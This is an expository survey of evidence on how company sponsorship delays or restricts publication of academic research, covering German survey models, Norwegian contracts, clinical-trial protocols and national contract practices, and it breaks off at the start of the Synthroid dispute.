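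Fields also differ widely in how often researchers share results before publication. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields about whether they did so, and why. According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, about 75 per cent shared results in biology, mathematics, agriculture and the social sciences, 67 per cent in the physical sciences, 55 per cent in engineering and only about 40 per cent in computer science. Researchers shared to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators, and some also did so to deter others from working on the same problem.

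Differences in what respondents believed about norms, competition and commercialisation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between fields in sharing before publication. That figure describes differences between fields, not the reticence of individual scientists. Low sharing may also lead to these beliefs, since computer scientists who rarely see early results may conclude that nobody expects to see them. Publishers' rules against early release may explain some of the difference. The survey does not measure delay, because a field that shares little before publication may still publish quickly.

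### How researchers describe the choice

Interviews reach fewer people than questionnaires but can show how researchers come to hold back results. Levin and colleagues interviewed their 22 British scientists for two hours each on average. Those with company partners described checks on papers that took 30 to 60 days, but also benefits from the partnership. All 22 held senior posts, so the interviews provide little evidence about students and junior staff, who may be less able to argue with a sponsor.

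*“Open science” meets commercial realities* (McLennan and Maslen, 2025) examines synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, in Australia. In 2021 and 2022, McLennan interviewed 15 scientists and seven people who handle patents, licences and contracts. The field has a tradition of free exchange, with public collections of standard genetic parts, and most of the scientists found their colleagues generous. Sharing was more restricted in company projects. A scientist who had worked both in universities and elsewhere said the team "would not share anything in a commercial project" and that the contract barred them from doing so without approval.

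Several interviewees shared their work on some projects and kept quiet on others. One, who had both a university post and a start-up company, described having "a split personality". Another thought that academics would want everything to be free, but did not object when companies protected methods that had cost them a great deal to develop. This is some evidence that secrecy depends partly on a company's terms, and that companies do not simply attract secretive researchers, though it rests on a few people's accounts of themselves.

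Universities' own commercialisation offices could also press researchers to keep quiet. One scientist's office wanted the group to say nothing until a certain stage of the patent process, which the scientist considered impossible for academics. Some groups ignored or bypassed these offices. One person who had worked in both research and commercialisation attributed the new caution to cuts in public funding, which had pushed research organisations to earn more from their discoveries. If American universities behaved similarly, that would help explain why trade secrecy doubled among scientists with no company funding.

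Some researchers decided what to disclose without consulting a university office. One university scientist considered, for each request, how commercially relevant the work was and whether the person asking might compete to commercialise it. Another was careful about how much detail to give at conferences, because a patent examiner might later find it. The interviewees disagreed about how easy it is to predict which results will be worth money. One technology transfer officer, whose job is to turn university research into products, said people sometimes recognise the value only afterwards. This uncertainty encourages researchers to withhold more than proves necessary.

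### What self-reports miss

The results in this section depend on who answered and what they chose to admit. In the 1997 survey, 1,227 people did not reply. If none of them had delayed a paper, the true share who had would be 12 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 48 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether the people who did not reply were more or less likely to have delayed a paper than those who did. Scientists with something to hide may not reply, while those with a grievance against a sponsor may be more willing to. Non-response would distort the gap between funded and unfunded scientists only if it worked differently in the two groups, which could easily happen when the survey is plainly about industry.

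Scientists probably under-report their own refusals out of embarrassment, since most say they believe in sharing. Among geneticists, 47 per cent reported being refused and 12 per cent reported refusing someone else. The figures for trainees, 23 and 7.9 per cent, show the same pattern. Part of the gap may have other causes. A few laboratories with popular materials get many requests and can refuse many people, and someone who never gets a reply may count it as a refusal when the other scientist simply forgot.

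Embarrassment could bias the comparison with company-funded scientists in either direction. Zinner thought researchers did not want to look as though they were "in the pocket of industry", which would make them play down a sponsor's interference. But blaming a contract is easier than admitting to fear of a rival, so company-funded scientists may be more candid about their delays.

Professors also answer questions about their laboratories without knowing everything that happens in them. A student who drops a topic because the sponsor would object may never tell the professor, and the 1985 survey of trainees suggests that such constraints were common where advisers had company funding.

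Delays that researchers impose on themselves are the hardest to count. The 2006 survey recorded papers delayed to hold back undesired results, whoever made the decision, but the counts of 30, 15 and 9 from the 33 universities cover only what sponsors had asked for. A researcher who expects a sponsor to object may put off writing the paper without being asked. If she then loses interest in an unfavourable result and never writes it up, she may not think of it as a delay. Failed experiments often go unpublished even without a sponsor, and one of the Australian university scientists complained that others waste time repeating them.

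## The German study of researchers' funding and publication restrictions

Czarnitzki and colleagues studied German researchers in a 2011 working paper, published in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in 2015. They asked whether restrictions on publishing become more common as the share of a researcher's funding from industry rises. The American surveys mostly compared scientists who had company money with scientists who had none, which puts a professor with one small company grant in the same group as a professor whose laboratory depends on companies. Czarnitzki and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the kind of researcher who takes it, which they believed nobody had done before.

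### The survey and its question

The data come from an online survey that the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim ran in 2008 to help evaluate a European Union funding programme. The institute approached researchers with doctorates at German universities and non-profit research organisations, but left out the universities of applied sciences, which focus on teaching. According to *Access to Research Inputs* (2015), a later paper by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Pellens on the same survey, the institute had email addresses for 16,269 scientists, of whom 2,797 answered at least one question. The 2011 study could use the answers of 1,060, about 6.5 per cent of the list. Their mix of fields and employers was close to that of German science as a whole, but the results may still suffer from non-response bias, as may those of the American surveys.

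The survey asked whether outside funding, public or private, had led to a total ban on publishing research, a partial ban, or a delay "due to contractual agreements". Czarnitzki and colleagues sorted the answers into four levels: no restriction, delay, partial ban and total ban. Researchers who had experienced both a delay and a ban were presumably counted only under the ban, so the figures for delay are probably too low. Respondents also gave their total outside budget for 2002 to 2006 and the percentage from each kind of sponsor. The industry share averaged 11 per cent among everyone with outside funding, and 28 per cent among those with any industry funding.

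Respondents did not have to report how long a delay lasted or what a ban covered, so a two-week delay for a patent check counts the same as a two-year delay, and leaving out a recipe counts the same as leaving out a result. The question also covered all sponsors together, so a researcher with company funding could have reported a ban imposed by a ministry.

### Half of company-funded researchers reported a restriction

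Of the 1,060 researchers, 856 had outside funding.

| Outside funding | Researchers | No restriction | Delay | Partial or total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some from companies | 341 | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Only from other sponsors | 515 | 85% | 7% | 7% |

The gap in bans, 41 per cent against 7, is far too wide to be due to chance. But 75 researchers without company money also reported a delay or a ban. Czarnitzki and colleagues mention that military agencies, like companies, benefit from keeping results secret. Civilian agencies can too. *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, a survey of health researchers by McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), found that 28 per cent of those funded by government agencies whose main business was not research reported pressure from the funder over their trial, compared with 19 per cent of those funded by dedicated research agencies.

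The table divides the 341 company-funded researchers by field, using averages from the German working paper. The counts are rounded. One printed share for the social sciences looks like a misprint, so the table instead gives that field the researchers left after subtracting the other three.

| Field | Company-funded researchers | No restriction | Delay | Partial or total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
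| Engineering | 129 | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Natural sciences | 73 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| Social sciences | 44 | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Life sciences | 95 | 68% | 12% | 20% |

Life scientists reported the fewest bans. Blumenthal's group surveyed life scientists, so the American figures may understate how restrictive company funding is in other fields, particularly engineering.

The share of company-funded researchers reporting a ban varied at least as much by employer. At the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research, about 30 of 40 reported one. So did about 23 of 36 at the Helmholtz Association, which runs large research facilities, but only two of 12 at the Max Planck Society, which concentrates on basic research. At universities about 67 of 219 did, or 31 per cent, which is a better figure than 41 per cent for universities alone. Czarnitzki and colleagues could not tell whether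 the applied institutes had more restrictions because of how they manage their contracts or because applied work attracts more of them.

Delays and bans also seem to affect different researchers. Among company-funded researchers, those who reported a delay had published as many papers on average as those who reported no restriction (about 35 each), and companies supplied about a quarter of the outside money in both groups. Those who reported a ban had published 15 papers on average, and companies supplied a third of their outside money. Delays seem to happen occasionally to productive scientists who patent, while bans seem more typical of contract research, in which the company may be buying an answer to its own question with no paper planned.

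### From the industry share to a probability

These percentages mix the effect of funding with the effects of field, employer and career. To hold such differences constant, Czarnitzki and colleagues used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The model multiplies each of a researcher's characteristics by a weight, chosen to best fit the data, and adds the results to get a score. It converts the score into a probability using the bell curve. A score of zero means a 50 per cent chance of a restriction, and a score of −0.665 means 25.3 per cent, the model's figure for an average researcher with outside funding.

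The weight on the industry share is 1.168. If the share rises by ten percentage points, say from 11 to 21 per cent, the score rises by a tenth of that:

Φ(−0.665 + 0.1 × 1.168) = Φ(−0.548) ≈ 0.29

Here Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of the score. The calculated chance of a restriction rises from 0.253 to about 0.29. The published figure is 0.297, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. The two figures may differ because of the correction for selection, which this short calculation ignores. The weight has a standard error of 0.210, so anything from about 0.28 to 0.31 would be consistent with the data.

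By the same arithmetic, a researcher with no company money has a 21 per cent chance of a restriction, and one with the average share for company-funded researchers has a 32 per cent chance. The raw figures are much further apart, at 15 and 50 per cent. Field and employer account for some of this gap. Another possible reason is that restrictions increase gradually with the share in the model, when signing a first company contract may matter more than how much money it brings.

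The later version of the analysis accounts for this. Oxford University Press' *Does industry sponsorship restrict the disclosure of academic research?* (2014), the researchers' own summary, separates the effect of taking any company money from that of relying on it more heavily. Taking any more than doubled the expected probabilities of delay and secrecy. Heavier reliance raised both further, secrecy more than delay, which matches the averages for people who reported bans.

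Among researchers with the same share of funding from industry, those with larger outside budgets reported more restrictions, probably because they had more contracts. Researchers who applied for more patents also reported more restrictions.

The bargaining models predict more delay for researchers in a weak position, and Czarnitzki and colleagues thought they had found this. In their preferred model, leaders of research groups and researchers with many papers were less likely to report restrictions. The result for group leaders is fragile because it appears only after the correction for selection. Leaders made up 79 per cent of both the researchers who reported no restriction and those who reported a ban. The result for papers appears with or without the correction, but a ban on publishing would itself reduce the number of papers a researcher has.

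### Correcting for who gets funded

The probit model alone does not account for selection, the possibility that the researchers who take sponsors' money are those who mind secrecy least. The usual correction fits two equations together, one predicting who has funding and the other predicting who, among the funded, reports a restriction. It also estimates whether the unexplained parts of the two are related and adjusts the weights accordingly.

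To separate the equations, the model needs at least one characteristic that affects whether a researcher gets funding but has no direct effect on restrictions. Czarnitzki and colleagues chose age and gender. Gender did not help, because its coefficient in the funding equation was 0.011 with a standard error about ten times as large, so the correction depends on age. Age might affect restrictions directly, since an older professor may have more standing to refuse a bad clause, or may have encountered one over more years of contracts. In their data, age made no significant difference to restrictions after they controlled for other factors. However, they also cite a study by the economist Carolin Haeussler in which older scientists shared less of the information that others requested.

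A bigger difficulty is that the correction compares the 856 researchers who had outside funding with the 204 who had none. The dispute is about differences among the funded researchers, such as between a biologist funded by government grants and an engineer funded by company contracts. If companies attract researchers who care little about openness, the correction will mostly not account for this.

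The estimates are also a little odd. The worry was that people who tolerate secrecy would be more likely to accept sponsors' money, which would make the unexplained parts of the two equations positively correlated. The estimated correlation was −0.916, and a value so close to −1 can be a sign that the data contain barely enough information to estimate the model. The correction lowered the weight on the industry share by 18 per cent, from 1.427 to 1.168. Both weights are more than five times their standard errors, so the association doesn't depend on the correction.

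### A weak instrument

The 2011 working paper makes a second attempt to estimate the effect of company funding on publication restrictions, using an instrument. An instrument is something that makes some researchers more likely to receive company funding but has no other connection with the restrictions. A lottery for company grants would be ideal, because winners and losers would be alike on average and any later difference in restrictions would have to come from the grant.

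Industry funding was not assigned at random, so Czarnitzki and colleagues used researchers' opinions of grant referees as an instrumental variable. Their survey had asked applicants to the European Union programme how transparent they found the referees' decisions. They reasoned that researchers who thought poorly of the referees would be more likely to turn to companies, but that this opinion should not itself affect secrecy. They used gender as a second instrument. The test could include only the 542 researchers who had applied to the programme.

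The instruments predicted the industry share poorly. The F-statistic, which measures how well they predict it, was 5.3, and economists usually want at least 10. The method roughly takes the difference in restrictions between people with good and bad opinions of the referees and divides it by the difference in their industry share. When the second difference is close to zero, a small error in either difference becomes a large error in the estimate.

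For the same 542 people, the ordinary probit gave a coefficient of 1.815, while the instrumental-variable estimate was 4.620 with a standard error of 2.182. With the larger coefficient, a ten-point increase in the share of funding from industry would raise the chance of a restriction from 25.3 per cent to about 42 per cent. The data are consistent with a figure anywhere from about 26 to 59 per cent, so the effect could be almost nothing or very large.

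The direction of the change in the estimate is also a problem. If secrecy-tolerant researchers had inflated the ordinary estimate, a good instrument should have lowered it, but it rose two and a half times. This can happen even with sound instruments, for example if researchers misremembered their budgets. But researchers' opinions of referees may be linked to secrecy for reasons other than funding. A scientist whose work is close to a product might do badly with European referees, resent it, and also work on subjects that companies prefer to keep quiet. The instruments passed a statistical test for this sort of flaw, but the test only checks whether the two give similar estimates, and estimates from weak instruments seldom differ clearly enough to fail it.

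Czarnitzki and colleagues write in their conclusion that they "cannot unequivocally state that this association is causal", and the statistics support this caution. They make stronger claims elsewhere. The abstract, which they kept for the journal article, describes the evidence as strong support for the view that industry sponsorship jeopardises disclosure, and the 2014 summary calls the results robust to selection and to unobserved differences.

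Still, even without statistics, the survey question gives some evidence that funding caused the restrictions. It asked about restrictions that had resulted from funding, so researchers were reporting the effects of a sponsor's terms, and a relaxed attitude to secrecy would not by itself produce a ban. It is unclear what would have happened under different funding. An engineer who faced a ban might have published everything with a public grant, or might never have done the project. If companies became the main funders of professors who now rely on public money, those professors might sign stricter contracts than their colleagues did, or refuse them.

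### Refused requests and Norwegian contracts

Few researchers have tested the German result further. Many of the later works that cite Czarnitzki and colleagues are about how company ties affect the number or influence of papers, and none of their titles suggests a repeat of the survey.

In the closest follow-up, *Access to Research Inputs*, Czarnitzki and colleagues studied data withholding among 837 of the same respondents. Since 2002, 32 of the 277 company-funded scientists had denied someone access to their results or materials, compared with 25 of the other 560. With field, employer and career held constant, company funding doubled the probability that a scientist had refused access, from 5 to 10 per cent. Outside funding in general made no difference.

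Walsh, Cohen and Cho, by contrast, found no link between refusals and industry funding among American biomedical researchers. The German sample was wider, but it contained only 57 refusers, and the survey didn't record how many requests each person had received or why they refused. The researchers attributed the refusals mainly to contract clauses, which is plausible but untested, and this time they did not correct for selection. Of the scientists who had refused a request, 47 per cent had themselves been refused one, against 14 per cent of the rest, as one would expect even without industry sponsorship if people share with colleagues who return the favour.

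Contracts provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In *The Fine Print of Collaboration*, Lie, Egelie and colleagues (2025) coded the contracts of 484 collaborations between universities and companies, all partly funded by the Research Council of Norway. The team included Grimpe, who worked on both German papers. If restrictions rise with the share of company money, they should fall as the public share rises. In Norway, a higher public share went with less company ownership of the results, but not with fewer publication or confidentiality restrictions.

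The German and Norwegian findings can both be right. Every Norwegian project had public money and a university–company contract, so the comparison includes no projects without company involvement. If having a contract at all matters more than the amount of company funding, and there is some sign of this in the German averages too, the company's share would make little difference among projects that all have one. Norwegian projects with many and varied partners had fewer restrictions, which Copenhagen Business School's *Large study* attributes to bargaining power, since no single partner can set the rules alone. The German survey could not have detected this pattern because it had no information on individual projects.

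The same doubt about selection arises in research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) leaves open whether companies change what scientists study or support those who already share their interests.

### What a better study would need

Czarnitzki and colleagues say the ideal study would assign company sponsorship at random, let the researchers negotiate and do the work, and measure how much they disclose. No company would agree to this, but some public programmes pay part of the cost of joint projects with industry, and they usually receive more good applications than they can fund. Drawing lots among applications that reviewers rate about equally would produce two comparable groups of researchers, one of which gets a company project. A study could then follow both groups and also record what the applicants who lost the draw did instead and whether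 they published it.

When funding isn't assigned at random, the next best method is to follow the same researchers over time. If a researcher reports no restrictions for five years, then signs a first company contract and reports several, a lifelong indifference to openness can't explain the change. A move to more applied work at the same time could explain it, so the study would have to record research topics as well as funding.

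Either design would need better measurements than the 2008 survey had. The natural unit is the project, because one laboratory may have a strict contract and an unrestricted one at the same time. A study would have to record who paid for each project, when the manuscript was ready, when the researchers submitted it, what they removed, and at whose request. It should include projects that never led to a manuscript, since a total ban on publication leaves no paper whose delay could be measured.

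Contract offices already hold part of this information, as the Norwegian study shows. A contract records what a company may do, and a researcher can say whether the company did it. Nobody in Germany matched contracts with researchers' accounts. Doing so for the same projects would show how often a right to delay a paper leads to a delay, and how long the delay lasts.

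## What companies ask for and what contracts allow

Surveys of companies can show what they asked for, and contracts and trial plans show what the other side accepted. These sources cover terms that a professor may never have read and so could not report, but they reveal much less about how often companies delay papers.

### What executives reported

Blumenthal's group surveyed companies as well as scientists. Between May and September 1994, it telephoned senior executives at US life-science companies, and 210 of the 306 companies it approached took part. Most hired professors as consultants. About 124 (59 per cent) paid for research at universities, and according to Campbell and colleagues they supported more than 1,500 projects.

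Later writers disagree about what these companies required. *Researchers Say Schools Cannot Rely on Industry*, Thiessen's article in Harvard's student newspaper, quotes the original 1996 paper. It found that 82 per cent of companies sometimes required university scientists to keep quiet to leave time for a patent application. In more than half of the companies, executives said that the research they supported often or sometimes produced information that stayed confidential "beyond the time required to file a patent". Campbell gave the second figure as 56 per cent in a talk in 2000. Times Higher Education's report on the talk left "sometimes" out of the first finding, which implied that the companies always made this demand.

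The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication* gives a third version, in which 58 per cent of the 210 companies required delays of more than six months. The wording Thiessen quotes has no six-month threshold. Times Higher Education gives the same percentage for companies that sponsored research, so the Commission may have mixed up two findings. Campbell and Bendavid (2003), in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences*, cite a separate National Institutes of Health review, in which 20 per cent of research relationships between universities and companies allowed a delay of more than six months. The 58 and 20 per cent could both be right, since the first would include any company with at least one such contract. The safest figures are still 82 and 56 per cent, both qualified by "sometimes".

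The 56 per cent figure is a share of companies, and the share of projects affected could be much lower. The sponsoring companies paid for an average of about 12 projects each. If each project had a 7 per cent chance of producing something that the company kept secret for longer than patent filing required, 58 per cent of companies with 12 projects would have at least one such case (1 − 0.93¹² ≈ 0.58). The 7 per cent is only a rough guide, because companies differ widely in how many projects they support and those that answered "often" must have had several cases. But it fits better than 56 per cent with the faculty survey of the same period, in which 14.5 per cent of scientists with company money reported a trade secret from their work.

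According to Thiessen, Ronald Breslow, then president of the American Chemical Society, told the Washington Post that the reason for the longer secrecy was that competitors can often find a way around a patent once a result is out. The economic models predict long delays in this situation. Breslow added that universities can also gain from waiting if their contracts give them royalties. Peter Lee, a lawyer at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said companies usually want secrecy for data, "not the publication of a thesis or ideas". If Lee was right, many of these secrets left gaps in papers but did not prevent their publication.

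### Delay clauses and deletion clauses

Nearly every American university lets sponsors delay publication temporarily. The economists Jerry and Marie Thursby (2007) report delay clauses in 90 per cent of university contracts. In the *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 94 per cent of 160 institutions allowed sponsors to delay publication to check manuscripts for proprietary information.

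Contracts usually allow only a short delay before publication. Campbell and colleagues put the normal review period at 30 to 90 days. A guide from the National Academies Press gives 45 days for review and another 30 to 75 for a patent application, a total of less than 120 days, which is close to the University of Michigan's opening terms. The 90 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects routine waits for a patent and is a poor measure of suppression.

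Clauses that let a company delete information from papers are less common than clauses that allow delay, but potentially more harmful, because the deleted information may never be published. In the early 1990s, Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed American research centres run jointly by universities and companies. Fifty-three per cent of the centres let companies delay papers, and 35 per cent let them delete information. For French public laboratories, Goddard and Isabelle found figures of 55 per cent for delay and 53 per cent for deletion.

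These percentages do not distinguish between two kinds of deletion. Michigan's terms let a sponsor remove only the confidential information that it supplied, while other clauses may let it remove the laboratory's own findings. Even the narrower right can keep findings out of a paper, as Kneller and colleagues point out in discussing a manufacturer whose university projects mainly concerned production processes. If the company supplies a secret process and the laboratory improves it, a paper about the improvement can hardly avoid revealing the process. Some of the Japanese companies that Kneller and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that their reviews had suppressed academic findings in this way.

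Universities' contract offices have reasons to accept strict terms from sponsors. In 2001, Campbell and Bendavid surveyed the senior technology transfer officers of the 100 American universities with the most money from the National Institutes of Health, and 79 replied. Half said they had lost a company partner at least once in the past year because researchers had published results, and 32 per cent had received at least one threat of a lawsuit for the same reason. Most universities set some limit on what a sponsor could demand, but 28 per cent of the officers reported no policy against research that could never be published without the sponsor's consent.

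### What trial protocols contain

Clinical trials leave better records than most research. An ethics committee must approve a trial's protocol before the trial starts. The protocol describes the design and often the terms between the company and the investigators, the doctors who run the trial. Anyone with access to a committee's files can therefore often read these terms, even for trials that were never published in a journal.

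For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues collected the protocols of randomised trials that six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between January 2000 and November 2003. They kept the 647 with any company involvement, from paying for everything to supplying the drug, and searched for the resulting articles up to April 2013. Nobody on the team read both the protocol and the article of the same trial, so knowledge of one could not influence their judgement of the other.

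Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of these (86 per cent), the company had the right to block a manuscript or at least review it. Another 39 placed no constraint on the investigators, and 24 referred to a separate document that Kasenda and colleagues could not obtain. Companies had the right to block or review in 92 per cent of the agreements for trials they ran themselves, compared with 26 per cent for trials that academic investigators ran with some help from a company.

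The 86 per cent leaves out the 191 protocols that did not mention publication, some of which probably had terms in a contract elsewhere. The share for all 647 would be 61 per cent if none of those trials or the 24 with separate documents had a restriction, and 94 per cent if all of them did.

Kasenda and colleagues planned to count the right to block and the right to review separately, but they merged the two after a peer reviewer's comment because the wording of many protocols was ambiguous. The 393 may therefore include both companies with a permanent veto and companies that could only read a paper and suggest changes. The University of Michigan's "Review, Not Approve" policy, which was designed to prevent vetoes, would fall into the same category as a veto. The study therefore does not show that companies can block publication in 86 per cent of trials.

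In a Danish-led study, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read 88 protocols of company-initiated trials and found that the company could have prevented publication in half of them. In another, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain the documents of 42 trials with company involvement that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The company could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials and review manuscripts in 30. Investigators had to comply with the company's comments in 13 of those 30 trials and did not have to in 14.

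The third study, *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012), shows that companies have other ways to influence a paper. It examined 69 company-run trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. It listed only three in which the company's influence came from a right to approve the manuscript, and five in which it came from a right to review or comment. In 56 others, a company employee was among the authors and could influence the text without a contract clause.

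The share of company-run trials with some constraint on publication barely changed in Denmark. It was 40 of 44 in 1994–95, 41 of 44 in 2004, and 29 of the 32 fully company-funded trials in a sample from 2012–13. Gøtzsche worked on all three Danish-led studies, so they are not independent, but Kasenda's group found a similar share in other countries.

Some of these constraints are reasonable. Nearly all the trials took place at many hospitals, so a doctor at one of them who published early would be reporting on a small fraction of the patients. Kasenda and colleagues accept restrictions that end when the main results are out, or that give time for a patent application. In 22 of the 42 trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied, investigators could not publish for a fixed period. Many of these clauses may have served one of these purposes, but neither purpose can justify a permanent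 veto.

### What readers and patients learn

Readers of a trial report seldom learn these publication terms. Kasenda and colleagues found articles for 268 of the trials whose terms they had been able to read.

| Terms in the protocol | Authors acknowledged a constraint | Authors suggested there was none | Authors did not mention it | All published trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could block or review | 45 | 18 | 177 | 240 |
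| No constraint | 1 | 7 | 20 | 28 |

Of the 268 articles, 197 did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they wished, but the protocols for 18 of those 25 trials let the company block or review the paper.

Despite the mismatch, those authors may have been honest. If the company gave up its right later or never used it, they could truthfully write that the decision to publish was theirs. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask whether this had happened. But the statements are of little use to readers. The protocol was restrictive in 90 per cent of all the published trials, in 90 per cent of those where the authors did not mention the subject, and in 72 per cent of those where they suggested complete freedom. Lundh and colleagues found the same problem in a smaller group of 12 company-funded trials that looked independent. In four of them, the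 authors wrote that the company had no part in writing the paper, although the protocol gave it one.

Paludan-Müller and colleagues compared trial protocols with the consent documents that patients receive before they join. None of the consent documents for the 30 trials with publication constraints mentioned those constraints. Many people volunteer partly to help future patients, and they might decide differently if they knew that the company could delay the results or dictate changes to the paper. In 23 of the 42 trials, the company could also stop the study early for any reason, which gave it a way to avoid an unwelcome result without a clause about publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses.

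### What medical schools say they accept

Two surveys of American medical schools questioned the offices that negotiate the contracts. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) describes the first. Kevin Schulman and colleagues asked 108 schools how closely their contracts followed standards that a committee of medical journal editors issued in 2001. At the median school, 1 per cent of contracts gave authors access to all the data from a trial at several hospitals, 40 per cent dealt with who controlled the manuscript, and fewer than 1 per cent guaranteed that the results would be published.

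Schulman counted missing protections, whereas Kasenda and colleagues counted rights the company held. A contract with no guarantee of publication does not necessarily let the company forbid publication, but it does leave investigators with little to rely on in a dispute, especially if the company holds the only complete set of data.

Michelle Mello and colleagues (2005) asked 122 schools which contract clauses they would accept, and 107 answered. About 85 per cent said they would refuse to let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether the results were published. Croasdale (2005) reports in *Drug trial agreements called into question* that many schools still let sponsors influence publication in other ways.

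Although 85 per cent of schools would refuse a company veto over publication, 92 per cent of the agreements for company-run trials in Kasenda's sample gave the company a right to block or review it. Part of the explanation is that the 92 per cent combines the two rights, and a school can refuse a veto but accept a review. Kasenda's trials also took place in other countries and were a little older. The difference may also arise because one protocol covers every hospital in a trial, while each hospital signs its own contract. Five of the protocols that Lundh and colleagues read allowed for separate agreements that would override their terms on publication or data ownership.

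The schools may also have described their standards more favourably than their contracts justified. Mello's team could not examine the contracts, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. HealthDay (2002) reported that the schools in Schulman's survey had signed an average of 103 agreements in the previous year. One person told HealthDay that sponsors were almost in a position to say "Take it or leave it". A company running a trial at dozens of hospitals can usually replace one that objects to a clause.

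### Japan, Britain and North America

Kneller and colleagues studied the contracts from the companies' side by interviewing managers at 90 companies in 2008 (20 in Canada, 21 in Japan, 29 in the UK and 20 in the United States) about an important project with a university. They distinguished projects that solve a problem set by the company from exploratory research with no clear application.

Japan gave companies the most control. Under its standard contracts for joint research, a company could restrict what the university published, and about half of the Japanese companies with focused projects said they sometimes did. Of the eight with exploratory projects, three restricted publication and three more said they might occasionally. Many Japanese manufacturers relied on trade secrets because foreign competitors could copy a production process undetected. A Japanese newspaper reported in 2007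 that partners in joint research at Tohoku University and elsewhere often did not apply for patents because the patent office publishes applications after 18 months.

In Britain, companies could pay for control over publication. Representatives of universities and industry wrote five model contracts, known as the Lambert agreements, which came into wide use by 2008. The first three let the university publish after a review and differ mainly in the company's rights to the results. Under the fourth, the company owns the results but the university can still publish. Under the fifth, the company also controls publication. A company that wants the fourth or fifth should pay at least the project's full economic cost, which includes salaries, buildings and equipment as well as direct expenses.

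None of the British companies with focused projects complained about confidentiality. Kneller and colleagues speculate that the Lambert agreements may have settled the matter in advance. Another possible explanation is that about half of those companies expected no patentable results, mostly because they were in a government-backed training partnership or working on software or data. The interviews also don't show how often anyone chose the fifth agreement.

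Charging companies the full cost of secret research at least keeps public money from subsidizing it. Some of the British companies resented the price. Even when a company pays it, scientists elsewhere still cannot see the results.

In Canada and the United States, university rules generally allowed publication to be delayed only to file patents and remove the company's own secrets. Kneller and colleagues knew of no North American university whose official policy allowed a delay of more than 12 months. Publication still caused friction, mostly in focused projects. One American engineering company wanted every detail of a project kept private, and settled for the right to review papers before submission. Half of the 26 North American companies that were start-ups or had focused projects worried that information would leak to competitors. In about four cases, the final compromise seems to have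 given the company some power over the university researchers' findings.

American companies could also avoid university rules by hiring professors as consultants. One software company had sponsored no university research for ten years and hired professors this way instead, so that it would own whatever they invented. Its chief executive said most of the professors preferred this. A start-up did this too, partly to avoid arguments about publication. Studies that look only at sponsored research agreements will miss these arrangements.

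Companies with exploratory projects were much more relaxed, except in Japan. None in the other three countries mentioned needing non-disclosure agreements. They valued new ideas more than particular results, and expected to make the profitable inventions later in their own laboratories. The companies' demands overall fit the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which company control does least harm when research is close to a product, because that is where most of them wanted control.

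The interviews are better evidence of each country's rules than of how often companies restrict papers. Kneller and colleagues warn against comparing rates. The British team found companies largely through a council's membership list and the Japanese team through newspaper reports. Most managers chose to describe a success.

### Rights that companies hold but do not use

Many companies never use the powers their contracts give them. One British company in the interviews could delay papers for up to nine months but had never done so, and one Japanese company said it always supported the freedom to publish. Five of the protocols that Lundh and colleagues read let the company publish the results without the authors' approval, yet academic authors appeared on every paper.

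Limited evidence suggests that restrictive clauses do not usually stop publication. In the survey that Science News covered, only about 4 per cent of medical researchers with company-funded trials said that a sponsor had asked them to withhold results. In Kasenda's figures, articles appeared for 61 per cent of trials whose sponsors had a right to block or review publication and for 72 per cent of trials without constraints. The second group had only 39 trials, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

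A publication veto can do a lot of damage even if companies rarely use it, provided they use it only on bad news. Suppose, for illustration, that companies can veto publication in 50 of 100 trials. Ten of the 100 go badly, five of them under a veto clause, and the companies block all five. Only 5 per cent of the trials disappear, and 90 per cent of the veto clauses go unused. But half of the bad results are missing, and doctors who read the other 95 trials will think the products work better than they do. A survey of contracts would find veto clauses in 50 per cent of trials, and a survey of blocked papers would find 5 per cent, but neither figure would show the size of the problem without the trial results.

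A company can also influence what gets published without a contract clause, through a co-author on its staff or a hint about the next grant. Public disputes over suppressed findings involve several kinds of pressure. A clause can affect researchers before anyone invokes it. Kneller and colleagues report that self-censorship is common in Japan, where some junior academics and doctoral students are uneasy about joining company-funded projects because they expect limits on what they can publish.

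## Documented disputes and the rules that followed

Many companies never use their power to hold back a paper, and surveys contain little information about what happens when one does. Three disputes from the 1990s show how a company can hold back research and how universities respond. In each, a researcher had found something that could hurt the company's sales or reputation.

### Betty Dong and Synthroid

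Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that an underactive thyroid gland fails to make. One brand, Synthroid, dominated the American market in the 1980s, helped by its maker's claim that rival versions were not equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to test that claim. According to *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas* (Sternberg, 1997), Flint chose her because she had already reported favourable findings about Synthroid, and paid $250,000 for the study. Under the contract she signed in 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company.

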